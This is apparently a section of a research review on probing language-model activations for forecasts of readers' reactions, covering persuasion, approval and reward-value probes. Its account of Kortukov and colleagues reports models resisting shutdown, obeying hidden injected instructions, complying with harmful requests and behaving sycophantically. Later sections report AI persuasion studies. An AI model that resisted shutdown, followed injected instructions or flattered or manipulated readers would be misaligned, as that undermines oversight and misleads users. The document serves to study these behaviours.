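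Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and those questions tended to have the lowest probe scores. Cencerrado and colleagues counted every "I don't know" as wrong, so the probe may partly detect what the model is about to answer rather than whether that answer is correct. Similarly, a probe for a reader's disappointment could succeed by detecting that the assistant is about to refuse.

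### Detection and prediction features

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, measured how the likely outcome shifts while a model is still writing. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers chose six behaviors that an answer either shows or doesn't show:

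- preferring a small reward now to a larger one later
- putting money ahead of other goals
- resisting shutdown
- helping with a harmful request instead of refusing
- obeying an instruction that someone has hidden in the material the model is working on
- telling users that they were right in a personal conflict when most people on an online forum thought they were wrong, which is a form of sycophancy

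To label the data, they sampled ten responses to each prompt and cut each response off after every sentence. They then had the model finish the response at least ten more times from each cut. The label is the share of these completions that show the behavior. This estimates P(a | q) by repeated sampling, where q is the prompt plus what the model has written so far.

For between 23% and 88% of the prompts, the first ten responses did not all turn out the same way, depending on the model and the behavior. Small differences in wording could matter a lot. The DeepSeek model complied with one harmful request 70% of the time after a first sentence that began "Okay, so I need to", but only 40% of the time after one that began "Alright, so I need to".

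Kortukov and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the label from the activations at the end of each sentence. They counted a prediction as accurate if it fell on the same side of 50% as the label. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 91% over the 24 combinations of model and behavior, and exceeded 70% in 20 of them. The predicted probabilities were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for refusal, hidden instructions and sycophancy, and by 20 to 30 points for the other three behaviors.

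A second set of probes of the same form was trained only on the final answers, where the behavior was already in the text. Researchers commonly obtain steering vectors from such text. These probes were poor at forecasting the behavior from the early and middle parts of the reasoning. The gap between the two sets of probes narrowed in the last third and had almost vanished by the final answer. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models use detection features to represent behavior already in the text and separate prediction features to represent behavior still to come.

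That conclusion may be somewhat too strong. A probe trained only on final answers may do badly on a chain of reasoning because the two kinds of text produce different activations, whatever the behavior. Either way, such a probe is bad at forecasting.

The same could happen with readers. A researcher might train a probe for deflation on messages from deflated users, apply it just before the assistant replies to the founder, and detect no deflation. The model could still be forecasting the founder's deflation in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from stories about characters who already feel the emotion, so low values before a reply would be only weak evidence that the model isn't forecasting that emotion in the reader.

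A probe that predicts the model's reply can easily be mistaken for one that predicts the reader's reaction. The sycophancy probe predicts whether the reply will take the user's side, and people generally like to hear that they were right. It would probably also predict well which users will be pleased, even though its training didn't use anyone's reactions.

Kortukov and colleagues also used their probes to control what the models wrote. At each step, the model produced ten candidate sentences, and a program kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behavior. In the DeepSeek model, choosing the lowest reduced sycophantic verdicts from 70% to 14%, and choosing the highest raised them to 94%. Because the method doesn't change the activations, it shows that an outside program can use the predictions, but not that the model itself relies on them.

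### Is the signal only a property of the prompt?

A skeptic could say that none of these results requires the model to represent its upcoming reply. Hard questions tend to get wrong answers and requests for honesty tend to get blunt ones, so a probe could predict either outcome by detecting the difficulty or the request, even if the model had not planned its reply.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, accepts part of this. Activations can't hold information that is missing from the input, so it is more useful to ask how the model organizes and uses the information it has. Sion tested whether a probe could read off the path that a model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. The probe got 2% of matched pairs right, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice.

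The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* outperformed text-based baselines. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with expected success, compared with 0.47 for a word-frequency classifier and 0.27 for question length. For gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting, the probe's correlation was only 0.40, so a long chain of reasoning seems to make the outcome harder to predict. Probes on the same activations predicted how difficult students had found the questions much more accurately (0.83 to 0.87), but that difficulty is a property of the prompt. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes predicting whether a model would intervene beat a word-frequency classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned, and substantially afterwards.

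Word frequencies are a crude summary of a prompt, however. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger baseline, the activations of a different model. They gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and predicted each model's correctness from its own activations and from those of the others. Overall, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own.

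The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the math problems. A probe could therefore predict whether Llama would succeed from signs that Gemma would. To remove this shortcut, the researchers tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations then had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best rival's AUROC and a perfect score. They had no advantage on math problems. A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they remember but mostly find the same math problems difficult.

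Another way to rule out the prompt as the explanation is to compare different answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this on logic puzzles with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the response stated an answer, and predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of puzzles, simple features of the question combined with the model's confidence in its own tokens predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. But when Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. There were only 73 pairs, but the prompt can't explain the difference within a pair. The words already written might explain it, since a language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48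 tokens did about as well as the probe.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each write 500 stories from the same prompt, "Write a long story". At the end of each event in a story, probes predicted whether later events would involve a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. For at least four events ahead, the probes beat a baseline that used only how common each type of change was. Their advantage over classifiers that used a summary of the story so far was reliable only for the next event.

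The first type of event covers changes in what a character thinks or feels. The model writes the character's reaction, so it is part of A, although it sounds a lot like S1. A user's reaction is different because it happens outside the model's text.

Much of the decodable information about a coming reply is therefore in the prompt or the words already written, but a small part seems to be specific to the model. This suggests a way to apply Ashuach and colleagues' comparison to readers. Two equally capable models that read the founder's message have the same evidence about the founder, but the assistant's activations can also contain information about what this particular assistant is likely to write. If a probe predicts the founder's reaction better from the assistant's activations than from the other model's, the extra accuracy probably comes from that information.

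## Persuasion probes

Persuasion is a natural place to look for S1, because a persuasive message changes what the reader believes.

In 2025, Jaipersaud and colleagues trained linear probes to follow persuasion through a conversation. They used activations from layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B and about 100 training conversations per class. GPT-4o wrote these conversations by playing both the persuader and the persuadee, the person whom the persuader tries to convince. The researchers trained separate probes for three things:

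- the outcome (whether the persuadee is persuaded)
- the persuadee's personality (high or low on each of five traits, such as agreeableness)
- the persuader's strategy (an appeal to logic, to emotion or to credibility)

Personality is a trait, so it belongs with S0, and strategy is a property of the persuader's message, A. Therefore, only the outcome probe could be detecting S1.

### Scores by turn

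The researchers tested the probes on two collections of dialogues. In DailyPersuasion, GPT-based agents persuade each other to do everyday things, such as volunteering at a food bank, usually in about 10 turns (messages from either side). In PersuasionforGood, one person tries to get another to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children, and the conversations average 20 turns. The label is whether the persuadee decided to donate. Persuasion succeeded in most of the original conversations, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more in which it failed.

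They ran the outcome probe after every turn, on the conversation so far, and calculated an AUROC across all the conversations in each collection.

| Collection | Early turns | Best turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyPersuasion (186 dialogues between models) | Low for most of the conversation | Perfect AUROC at the second-last turn | High |
| PersuasionforGood (401 dialogues, mostly about small donations) | Low from turn 1 to turn 7 | Turns 8, 10 and 12 | Low again from turn 16 to turn 19 |

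When the researchers simply asked Llama whether the persuadee had been persuaded, its answers were most accurate at roughly the same turns.

The other probes had mixed results. The personality probes did best on extraversion, but prompting beat them on conscientiousness. The strategy probe was hard to score because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly about which strategy a message used. The researchers therefore used GPT-4.1-Nano's labels as a reference, and at most turns the probe's outputs were closer to those labels than Llama's own answers were.

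### Which quantity the outcome probe reads

The probe is most accurate on the turns where persuadees announce their decisions. In the donation conversations, people usually say whether they will give around the middle, and the rest is practical details and goodbyes. In the synthetic dialogues, the persuadee typically stays skeptical until the last turn or two. The probe therefore seems to detect a yes or no that is already in the text. Of the five quantities, it mostly measures U after U has appeared in the text, so it is a detection feature rather than a prediction feature.

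The probe's drop in accuracy in the late turns, once the conversation has moved on to other things, supports this. Someone who agrees to donate on turn 10 is normally still a donor on turn 18, so a probe for the person's state should stay accurate. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that the later text causes the drop.

The conversation with the polite goodbye shows the same pattern in one person. The persuadee asks friendly questions about the charity for 14 turns, then says "I just can't see doing that", and the probe's output falls sharply. It is still low when the persuadee explains that they choose their own charities, and it rises again only at the goodbyes.

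The probe also classified single messages from DailyPersuasion persuadees with 91% accuracy without the rest of the conversation. Deleting "No" or "not" from a refusal changed the probe's output strongly, while deleting "Ok" from an acceptance had a weaker effect.

One result looks more like a forecast. When the researchers removed the last turn of each DailyPersuasion dialogue, the probe still classified 95% of the dialogues correctly. But persuasion succeeded in most of these dialogues, which inflates the accuracy. Persuadees also often give in gradually. The food bank volunteer, for example, says "Maybe I can give it a try" two turns before agreeing. The perfect AUROC at the second-last turn is similarly ambiguous, because by then the persuadee may have partly agreed, or fully agreed with only the persuader's thanks still to come.

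The probe could learn little else from its training data, because the prompts for GPT-4o specified in advance whether the persuadee would accept and on which turn. In one prompt, a school principal had to grow more and more convinced by a teacher's proposal but not reveal a decision until the fourth reply. The principal would have accepted on schedule whether the teacher's arguments were good or bad. The data are therefore weak evidence of which messages persuade people, much as dialogues with fixed emotions are weak evidence of how a reply changes someone's mood.

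Llama also didn't write any of the dialogues. Jaipersaud and colleagues used it as a stand-in for convenience, and they expect probes to be most useful on a model that is doing the persuading. A model that reads other people's arguments has no reply of its own to plan, which rules out one source of confusion. But even a perfect forecast in this setup would show only that Llama can predict how someone else's argument will be received.

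### What would count as a forecast

The early turns are where a forecast would have to appear, because the persuadee hasn't decided yet. The scores there are low, but even a fairly high score could come from a few people who make up their minds early. Suppose that by turn 7 a share v of the eventual donors have already said yes, and nobody else has given any hint. A probe that only detects a spoken yes ranks those donors above every non-donor and can't separate the remaining pairs, which count as half. Its score is

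AUROC = v + (1 − v)/2 = (1 + v)/2

If 40% of the donors have already agreed, the AUROC is 0.7, although the probe has forecast nothing.

An early probe score counts as a forecast only if the persuadee hasn't yet expressed a view. The probe should also beat a good text classifier that sees the same turns. The conversations in which persuasion fails should be real, because if GPT-4.1 wrote many of them, a probe can succeed by recognizing GPT-4.1's style.

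The personality probes came closest to an early prediction. Jaipersaud and colleagues flagged a persuadee as a likely refusal if the probes gave a probability below 0.2 for agreeableness or above 0.8 for neuroticism. In the donation conversations, this caught a large share of the failures at turns 3 to 5, with few false alarms. High agreeableness, however, was a poor sign that someone would donate. Some of the people flagged had probably already shown reluctance. One of them said on turn 4 that they couldn't afford to give anything. If the signal is personality, the forecast depends on S0 alone and would be the same whatever the persuader said next.

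### Stopping before the persuadee replies

Two changes would turn the outcome probe into a post-response probe. The researcher would read the activations at the end of the persuader's message, before the persuadee answers, and would compare different messages sent at the same point in the same conversation. Let c be the conversation so far, let a₁ and a₂ be two messages that the persuader could send next, and let f be the probe's output. The test is whether

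f(c, a₁) − f(c, a₂)

matches the difference in what persuadees believe after reading each message. The persuadee's personality, earlier doubts and polite manner are all in c. A probe that reads only those gives the same output twice, so the difference is zero. The probe could still be detecting that a₁ is the better argument for almost anyone, which is why matched-response designs also need to vary the reader. And if the question is whether a model represents its own effect on people, the model under study should write both messages.

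Some existing data are close to what a persuasion probe would need. On the online forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compared similar counterarguments to the same opinion and found that their wording helps predict which one succeeds, especially when compared with the wording of the original post. Language models have also been asked to make this prediction. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives a model the post and one reply and asks whether the poster's view changed. *Change My View?* (2026) has a model rate the chance of a change from 1 to 10 while the discussion is still going on. A post-response probe would look for the same prediction in the model's activations instead of asking the model for it.

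A delta is still something the poster writes, though, so it belongs to U. A poster whose confidence drops from 90% to 70% may well not award one. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. It questioned the models about their opinions as they exchanged posts, and their answers showed changes that they rarely stated in the posts.

Asking people directly is better. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages, and at the end. These ratings are close to the labels a probe for S1 needs. In one analysis, 44 people barely changed their ratings, and 40 changed theirs a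 lot, mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back, which a single rating at the end would have missed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated questions may have affected the answers.

They also show why simulated persuadees are a poor substitute. In one case, a language model playing the persuadee changed its belief by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 in response to GPT-5's arguments, but by 0.89 when the persuader merely repeated its position in one sentence every turn. A probe trained on such labels would learn what changes that simulator's beliefs.

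### Three kinds of theory of mind

Behavior provides a different kind of evidence. If a model persuades people by estimating how a message will affect them, it should need to know what they believe and want, and it should ask when it doesn't know. Psychologists call the ability to understand behavior in terms of mental states "theory of mind". Moore and several other researchers distinguish three kinds of it in their work on persuasion, which the founder can illustrate:

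- **Associative theory of mind** links observable cues to behavior. A model might have learned that people who announce a plan proudly tend to answer criticism curtly.
- **Causal theory of mind** treats mental states as causes. The founder defends the plan because of a belief that deliveries are profitable, so correcting that belief should change what the founder does.
- **Planning theory of mind** uses such a causal understanding to choose what to say. The assistant might first ask what the founder thinks a delivery costs, because the answer determines which fact will be convincing.

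A probe might find a forecast of the reader's reaction in a model with any of these kinds of theory of mind. But a model with only associative theory of mind could go straight from cues to a suitable reply, without separately estimating the reader's state. Planning theory of mind most clearly needs S1, because the planner compares messages by the states they would produce in the reader.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests for it with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things. In a scenario about AI policy, these are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target is a simple program that always prefers the proposal that best fits its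 values, given what it knows. It answers questions honestly but doesn't volunteer information.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target currently prefers C. The target likes safety and fast development. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the target chooses B and the persuader loses. In every game, the persuader must reveal two facts and withhold two others to win. The rules prevent lying.

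A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely wins. With n random picks from the nine facts, repeats allowed, the chance of revealing both necessary facts and neither harmful one is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that both necessary facts then come up among the remaining seven. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6. The researchers set a slightly higher baseline of 10%.

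The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to find out by asking in the "hidden" condition. The researchers recruited 124 people, who played about 200 games in each condition, and ran 200 games in each with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

People won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70%, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. None of the models did well in the hidden games, where o1-preview did 11 percentage points worse than people and its success rate wasn't significantly above the baseline.

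The transcripts show why. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of their games, while no model did so in more than 23%. On the first turn of the hidden games, people revealed about 0.5 facts on average, while o1-preview revealed about 2.3, so it started to argue before it had learned which arguments would work.

### When the target is a person

The target program can't be flattered, bored or impressed, so the game shows little about ordinary persuasion. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with OpenAI's o3 and gradually made the target more human. Their first experiment reused the program and the earlier human results. In the second, with 152 participants, people played the target using values the researchers assigned. In the third, with 79 participants, the targets followed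 their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 failed when it had to find out what the target thought, but it succeeded against people in about half of the hidden games, at least as often as human persuaders did. Yet with assigned values, it asked people about their knowledge or values just 0.4 times per hidden game, compared with 4.7 times against the program. It also revealed more than twice as many facts per game as human persuaders did.

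Moore and colleagues then calculated what the program would have chosen if given the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 and the human persuaders would each have persuaded it only 2% of the time, so neither relied much on the careful selection of facts needed to persuade the program.

Given their assigned values, the human targets never did worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they did better. The program doesn't switch when two options look equally good, whereas a person may go along with the persuader. People also volunteer information. When the choice involves their own values, they may even change what they care about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

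The figures for people are less certain than those for the program. The researchers had to exclude many games because the target's initial choice didn't match the target's values, leaving 184 games in the second experiment and 146 in the third. The 94% comes from only 18 games.

Larger studies also suggest that persuasion requires little knowledge of the individual. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method of personalization added more than one point. The changes that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of checkable claims in the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes much of AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to its greater number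 of checkable claims.

A model's ability to persuade is weak evidence that it represents S1. A model can persuade people by giving them many relevant facts, without estimating how a particular reader will respond. A probe for persuasion could then be detecting from the activations that the message contains many claims, which is a property of A. Such a probe would predict belief change fairly well on average. To find out whether the model represents anything more, researchers would need cases where the same facts convince one reader but not another.

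Results from the revealed games suggest the opposite. In these games, the prompt gives the model S0, and a good choice of facts depends on what the target would prefer after learning them. Moore and colleagues argue that o3 could win by a heuristic, matching the available facts to the target's stated preferences. But o3 also has to avoid facts that would make the third proposal more attractive, and it won 65% of these games, far more than random disclosure would. That suggests o3 does some calculation of what the target will choose next, though it may do this as arithmetic in its written reasoning, without anything like an impression of another mind.

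### What a failed task leaves open

Failure in the hidden games doesn't show that a model has no representation of the target's mental state. To win, the persuader has to realize that information is missing, ask for it, remember the answers, work out the effect of each disclosure and stop in time. o3's results suggest that it is bad at eliciting mental states but good at computing with them, two abilities that Moore and colleagues distinguish. They note that limits on planning or memory, or the program's unusually unhelpful replies, could explain some of the failures.

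Two small changes to the original game helped o1-preview win much more often. When Moore and colleagues showed it one example of a well-played game, it won 60% of the hidden games. When they replaced free conversation with an explicit choice on each turn between asking and revealing, it won 80%, about as many as when it could see the target's mental state. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences did not help. These variants had only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once something prompted it to ask. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions in these variants but didn't win more, so they seem to have had another problem as well.

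Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability appears in a particular situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. A model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures a related gap, a model's accuracy at identifying mental states minus its accuracy at using them to predict or evaluate what people do. A model with a large gap would seem to lack information that it has. Probes have found such cases with users' ages and characters' false beliefs.

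Models can also learn to ask. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to persuade a simulated person, played by a larger model. After each exchange, they put three yes-or-no questions to the simulated person, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They defined its belief B as the average, over the three questions, of the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Part of the persuader's reward for turn t was proportional to

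(B_t − B_{t−1})/2

which is positive when the simulated person has become more receptive since the previous turn. This is a reward for changing a reader's state, although the researchers measured that state after the reply rather than before it.

The trained persuader opened with questions about the other side's concerns in about 80% of conversations and moved on to detailed plans afterwards. It won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. Without the reward for belief change, the figure was 35.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also asked first and proposed later, with no special training, so the failure to ask in MindGames is not common to all models. (The version of o3 in the 2026 study dates from April 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it.)

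Still, a persuader that asks good questions may not be planning around the answers. Training could have reinforced opening with a question simply because doing so tends to increase the reward. The persuader's activations might contain a forecast of B, since the reward depended on it, but Liu and colleagues took their measurements from the simulated person, not the persuader. *ToMAP* (2025) gives a persuader a separate module that estimates how far the other side agrees with each counterargument. The module makes the persuader more effective in long conversations, but this doesn't show whether the model had already formed such an estimate itself.

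MindGames would be a useful setting for a probe because its target makes S1 and U easy to tell apart. The target is a program whose preference after each message follows from a fixed rule, so the researcher knows it exactly. The program replies to a new fact with a scripted acknowledgment, whether or not the fact has changed its preference. A probe at the end of the persuader's message therefore can't predict the new preference by forecasting the reply. DeepSeek-R1 is a candidate for this test because its weights can be downloaded and it won most of its revealed games. The researcher would have to check that the model had not already written the target's next choice in its reasoning.

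## Probes for approval and reward

Readers can like or dislike a message, as well as believe or doubt it. Liking is the part of S1 closest to what developers measure when they train assistants on ratings, so an assistant might learn to estimate how much a reader will like its reply.

### What counts as predicted approval

Predicted approval is a model's estimate of how much the person it is answering will like the response after reading it, made before any of that person's reaction appears in the text. If L is the reader's liking, q the conversation so far and a the response, predicted approval is the model's own estimate of

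E[L | q, a]

Expected approval is how much this reader would like the response on average, given the conversation and the response itself. While the response is unfinished, the model would also have to average over the ways the response might continue.

Only the reader has direct access to L. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model to its user, treats satisfaction as a judgment by the user that neither the model nor an outside program can observe. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as a rater's score, a reward model's output or the correctness of the answer.

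All of these can come apart. Suppose the founder of the meal-delivery company asks how much the company loses on each meal. Customers pay $7 and each delivery costs $9, so the answer is $2. The assistant courteously replies that the company loses $3 per meal and that the plan can't work as it stands. On a scale from 0 to 10, the results might be:

| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's private liking | 3 | The founder feels deflated |
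| Rater's score | 7 | A hired rater finds the reply clear and candid, and doesn't check the subtraction |
| Reward model's output | 9 | The reward model has learned that raters prefer polite, well-organized replies |
| Correctness | 0 | The loss is $2, not $3 |

If the assistant expected the founder to rate the reply about 5 in private, that 5 would be its predicted approval. The prediction would be too high, but it would still be an estimate of the founder's actual approval, the 3, and not of the other numbers. Asking the founder for a score wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a polite founder might give the reply an 8.

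A reward model's output is also hard to compare between conversations. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, point out that the usual training uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(q) to every score for prompt q leaves that difference unchanged:

[r(q, a₁) + c(q)] − [r(q, a₂) + c(q)] = r(q, a₁) − r(q, a₂)

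In theory, then, a 9 for the founder's reply and a 6 for a reply about train times don't show which reply is better. In practice, scores vary fairly predictably with the prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues had five chat models each write 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, then averaged the reward model's scores for each prompt and chat model. They predicted these averages with a linear model that used only an embedding of the prompt from an unrelated program. With one of their reward models, this explained 46% to 59% of the variation, depending on the chat model. A probe that predicts reward scores before the reply must beat this baseline, which doesn't use the chat model's activations.

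An approval probe can also respond to correctness. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from features that a sparse autoencoder finds in Gemma-2-9b-it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On a dataset about truthfulness, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement is correct. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good, so an approval probe might respond to anything the model represents as good.

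### Value estimates and reward prediction errors

Reinforcement learning has a standard name for an expected score. The value estimate is

V(h) = E[R | h]

or the average score R that follows when the activations are h. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(h) is the probability that the answer will be right. If R were the reader's actual liking, V(h) would be an estimate of approval. Finding a value estimate in a model therefore says little about readers until we know what R was.

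The estimate changes as the model writes. The reward prediction error, also called the temporal-difference error, is the change in the estimate after new text plus any reward received:

δ_t = r_t + V(h_t) − V(h_{t−1})

Here r_t is the reward at step t, which is usually zero until the end. (Many versions also multiply V(h_t) by a discount factor slightly below 1.)

Suppose the founder will report honestly whether the reply was deflating, and R is 1 if it wasn't. With the probabilities used earlier for the founder's reactions, V is 0.44 before the assistant replies. After the assistant writes the courteous criticism, V falls to 0.3, so δ is −0.14. The founder then reports feeling deflated, so the reward is 0. No further reward can come, so δ is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The two errors add up to −0.44, which is the final reward minus the first estimate.

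Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a reason why a capable model might contain such an estimate. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, the best way to choose the next piece of text satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where s is the text so far, π(a | s) is the probability of writing a next, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after writing a, V(s) is the value of the text so far, and τ sets how random the choices are. The probabilities of different continuations therefore carry information about expected reward.

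Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation, not proof. The equation is also consistent with a model that has no value estimate. If the expected reward of every option rises by the same amount, V(s) rises by that amount too, and the probabilities don't change. A model needs to rank its possible replies to write the one readers like best, but it doesn't need to know how much they will like it.

### The reward-subsystem study

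Xu and colleagues searched for value estimates in models that were mostly solving math and reasoning problems. The reward was 1 if the final answer passed a check and 0 if it didn't. Neither the reward nor the tests involved human reactions.

Xu and colleagues' probe was a small two-layer network that read the activations of a single layer. They trained it to minimize the squared reward prediction errors over the tokens of each response, so each estimate had to be consistent with the next one and with the final result. They then ranked the individual numbers in the activation vector, which they call neurons, by the size of the probe's weights on them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. When they tested the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the AUROC hardly fell even with less than 1% of the neurons remaining. They call these remaining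 neurons "value neurons".

Predictions at the end of the prompt were modestly accurate, with the value neurons' AUROC averaging 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Linear probes like those of Cencerrado and colleagues averaged 0.60, and question length alone gave 0.62. The 0.67 may be slightly too high, because it uses the level of pruning that worked best. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. At the last token of a finished response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

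"Dopamine neurons" are named after brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. Xu and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct answer at each paragraph break by repeated sampling, much as Kortukov and colleagues did after each sentence, and took the change over a paragraph as its prediction error. They trained a second probe to predict this error from the activations averaged over the paragraph and, as before, pruning left a small set of neurons.

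One of these neurons peaked where a solution reached its key step and dipped where another solution went wrong, but the overall relationship was looser. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. Still, when the probe picked the best of four candidates at each step, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 66.1% for random picks.

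For the ablation, the researchers set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and measured how well the same 7-billion-parameter model performed.

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition math | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
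| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

These figures are for layer 2. In layer 5, the same procedure reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2%. Zeroing random neurons in layers 2 to 5 changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

So the model needs these neurons to solve problems, but perhaps not because they estimate success. Zeroing neurons that hold intermediate results would also ruin a calculation, and might leave factual recall intact, since its answers are short and errors have little time to build up. Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary and warn that a probe trained on other samples might select different neurons, and that the selected ones may overlap with positions where activations are unusually large. The evidence would be more specific if an intervention changed how confident the model was, or how soon it abandoned a bad approach, without affecting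 its arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the value neurons. Many of the top 1% in the original Qwen-2.5-7B were also in the top 1% in two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Shared neurons made up 0.28 and 0.29 of all neurons in either set, against 0.005 for random sets. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* came to a similar conclusion with models trained on an emotionally neutral maze. Reward appeared to act on an existing estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals, and the vector for punished paths aligned with negative emotions. Earlier, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) found features resembling reward prediction errors in Llama 3 70B while it worked through reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt.

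In all this work, the reward comes from a task, not from a reader. Xu and colleagues have not tested open-ended writing, such as a reply to the founder, where reward is harder to define. Estimates of correctness and of the founder's approval could even move in opposite directions. When the assistant finds the flaw in the business plan, the first should rise and the second should fall.

### Learned feedback patterns

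In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on the kind of feedback that developers use to train assistants. They define learned feedback patterns as patterns in the activations that a model acquires during this training and that help it score well. They trained four small models, with 70 million to 2 billion parameters, and tested whether probes could recover the feedback from the activations.

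In one task, three of the models learned to complete movie reviews cheerfully. The reward came from a word list:

reward = (1/5) × (sum of the sentiment scores of the words)

limited to the range from −10 to 10. Ten people had rated each word on the list from −4 to +4, but nobody rated the reviews that the models wrote. The other two tasks used pairs of replies. In one, the preferred reply was more helpful and harmless, and in the other, it was more toxic.

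To train the probes, Marks and colleagues made positive, neutral and negative versions of the same text, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". For the tasks with paired replies, the versions differed in how harmful they were. The probes took as input sparse-autoencoder features from the five layers that feedback training had changed most.

The probes classified feedback as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy for every model. When they predicted the scores of individual words, the rank correlations were between 0.02 and 0.09, and only one of the three was statistically significant. The predicted scores had the correct sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. One exception was "precious", which one probe scored at −0.81, although its score on the list was 2.7.

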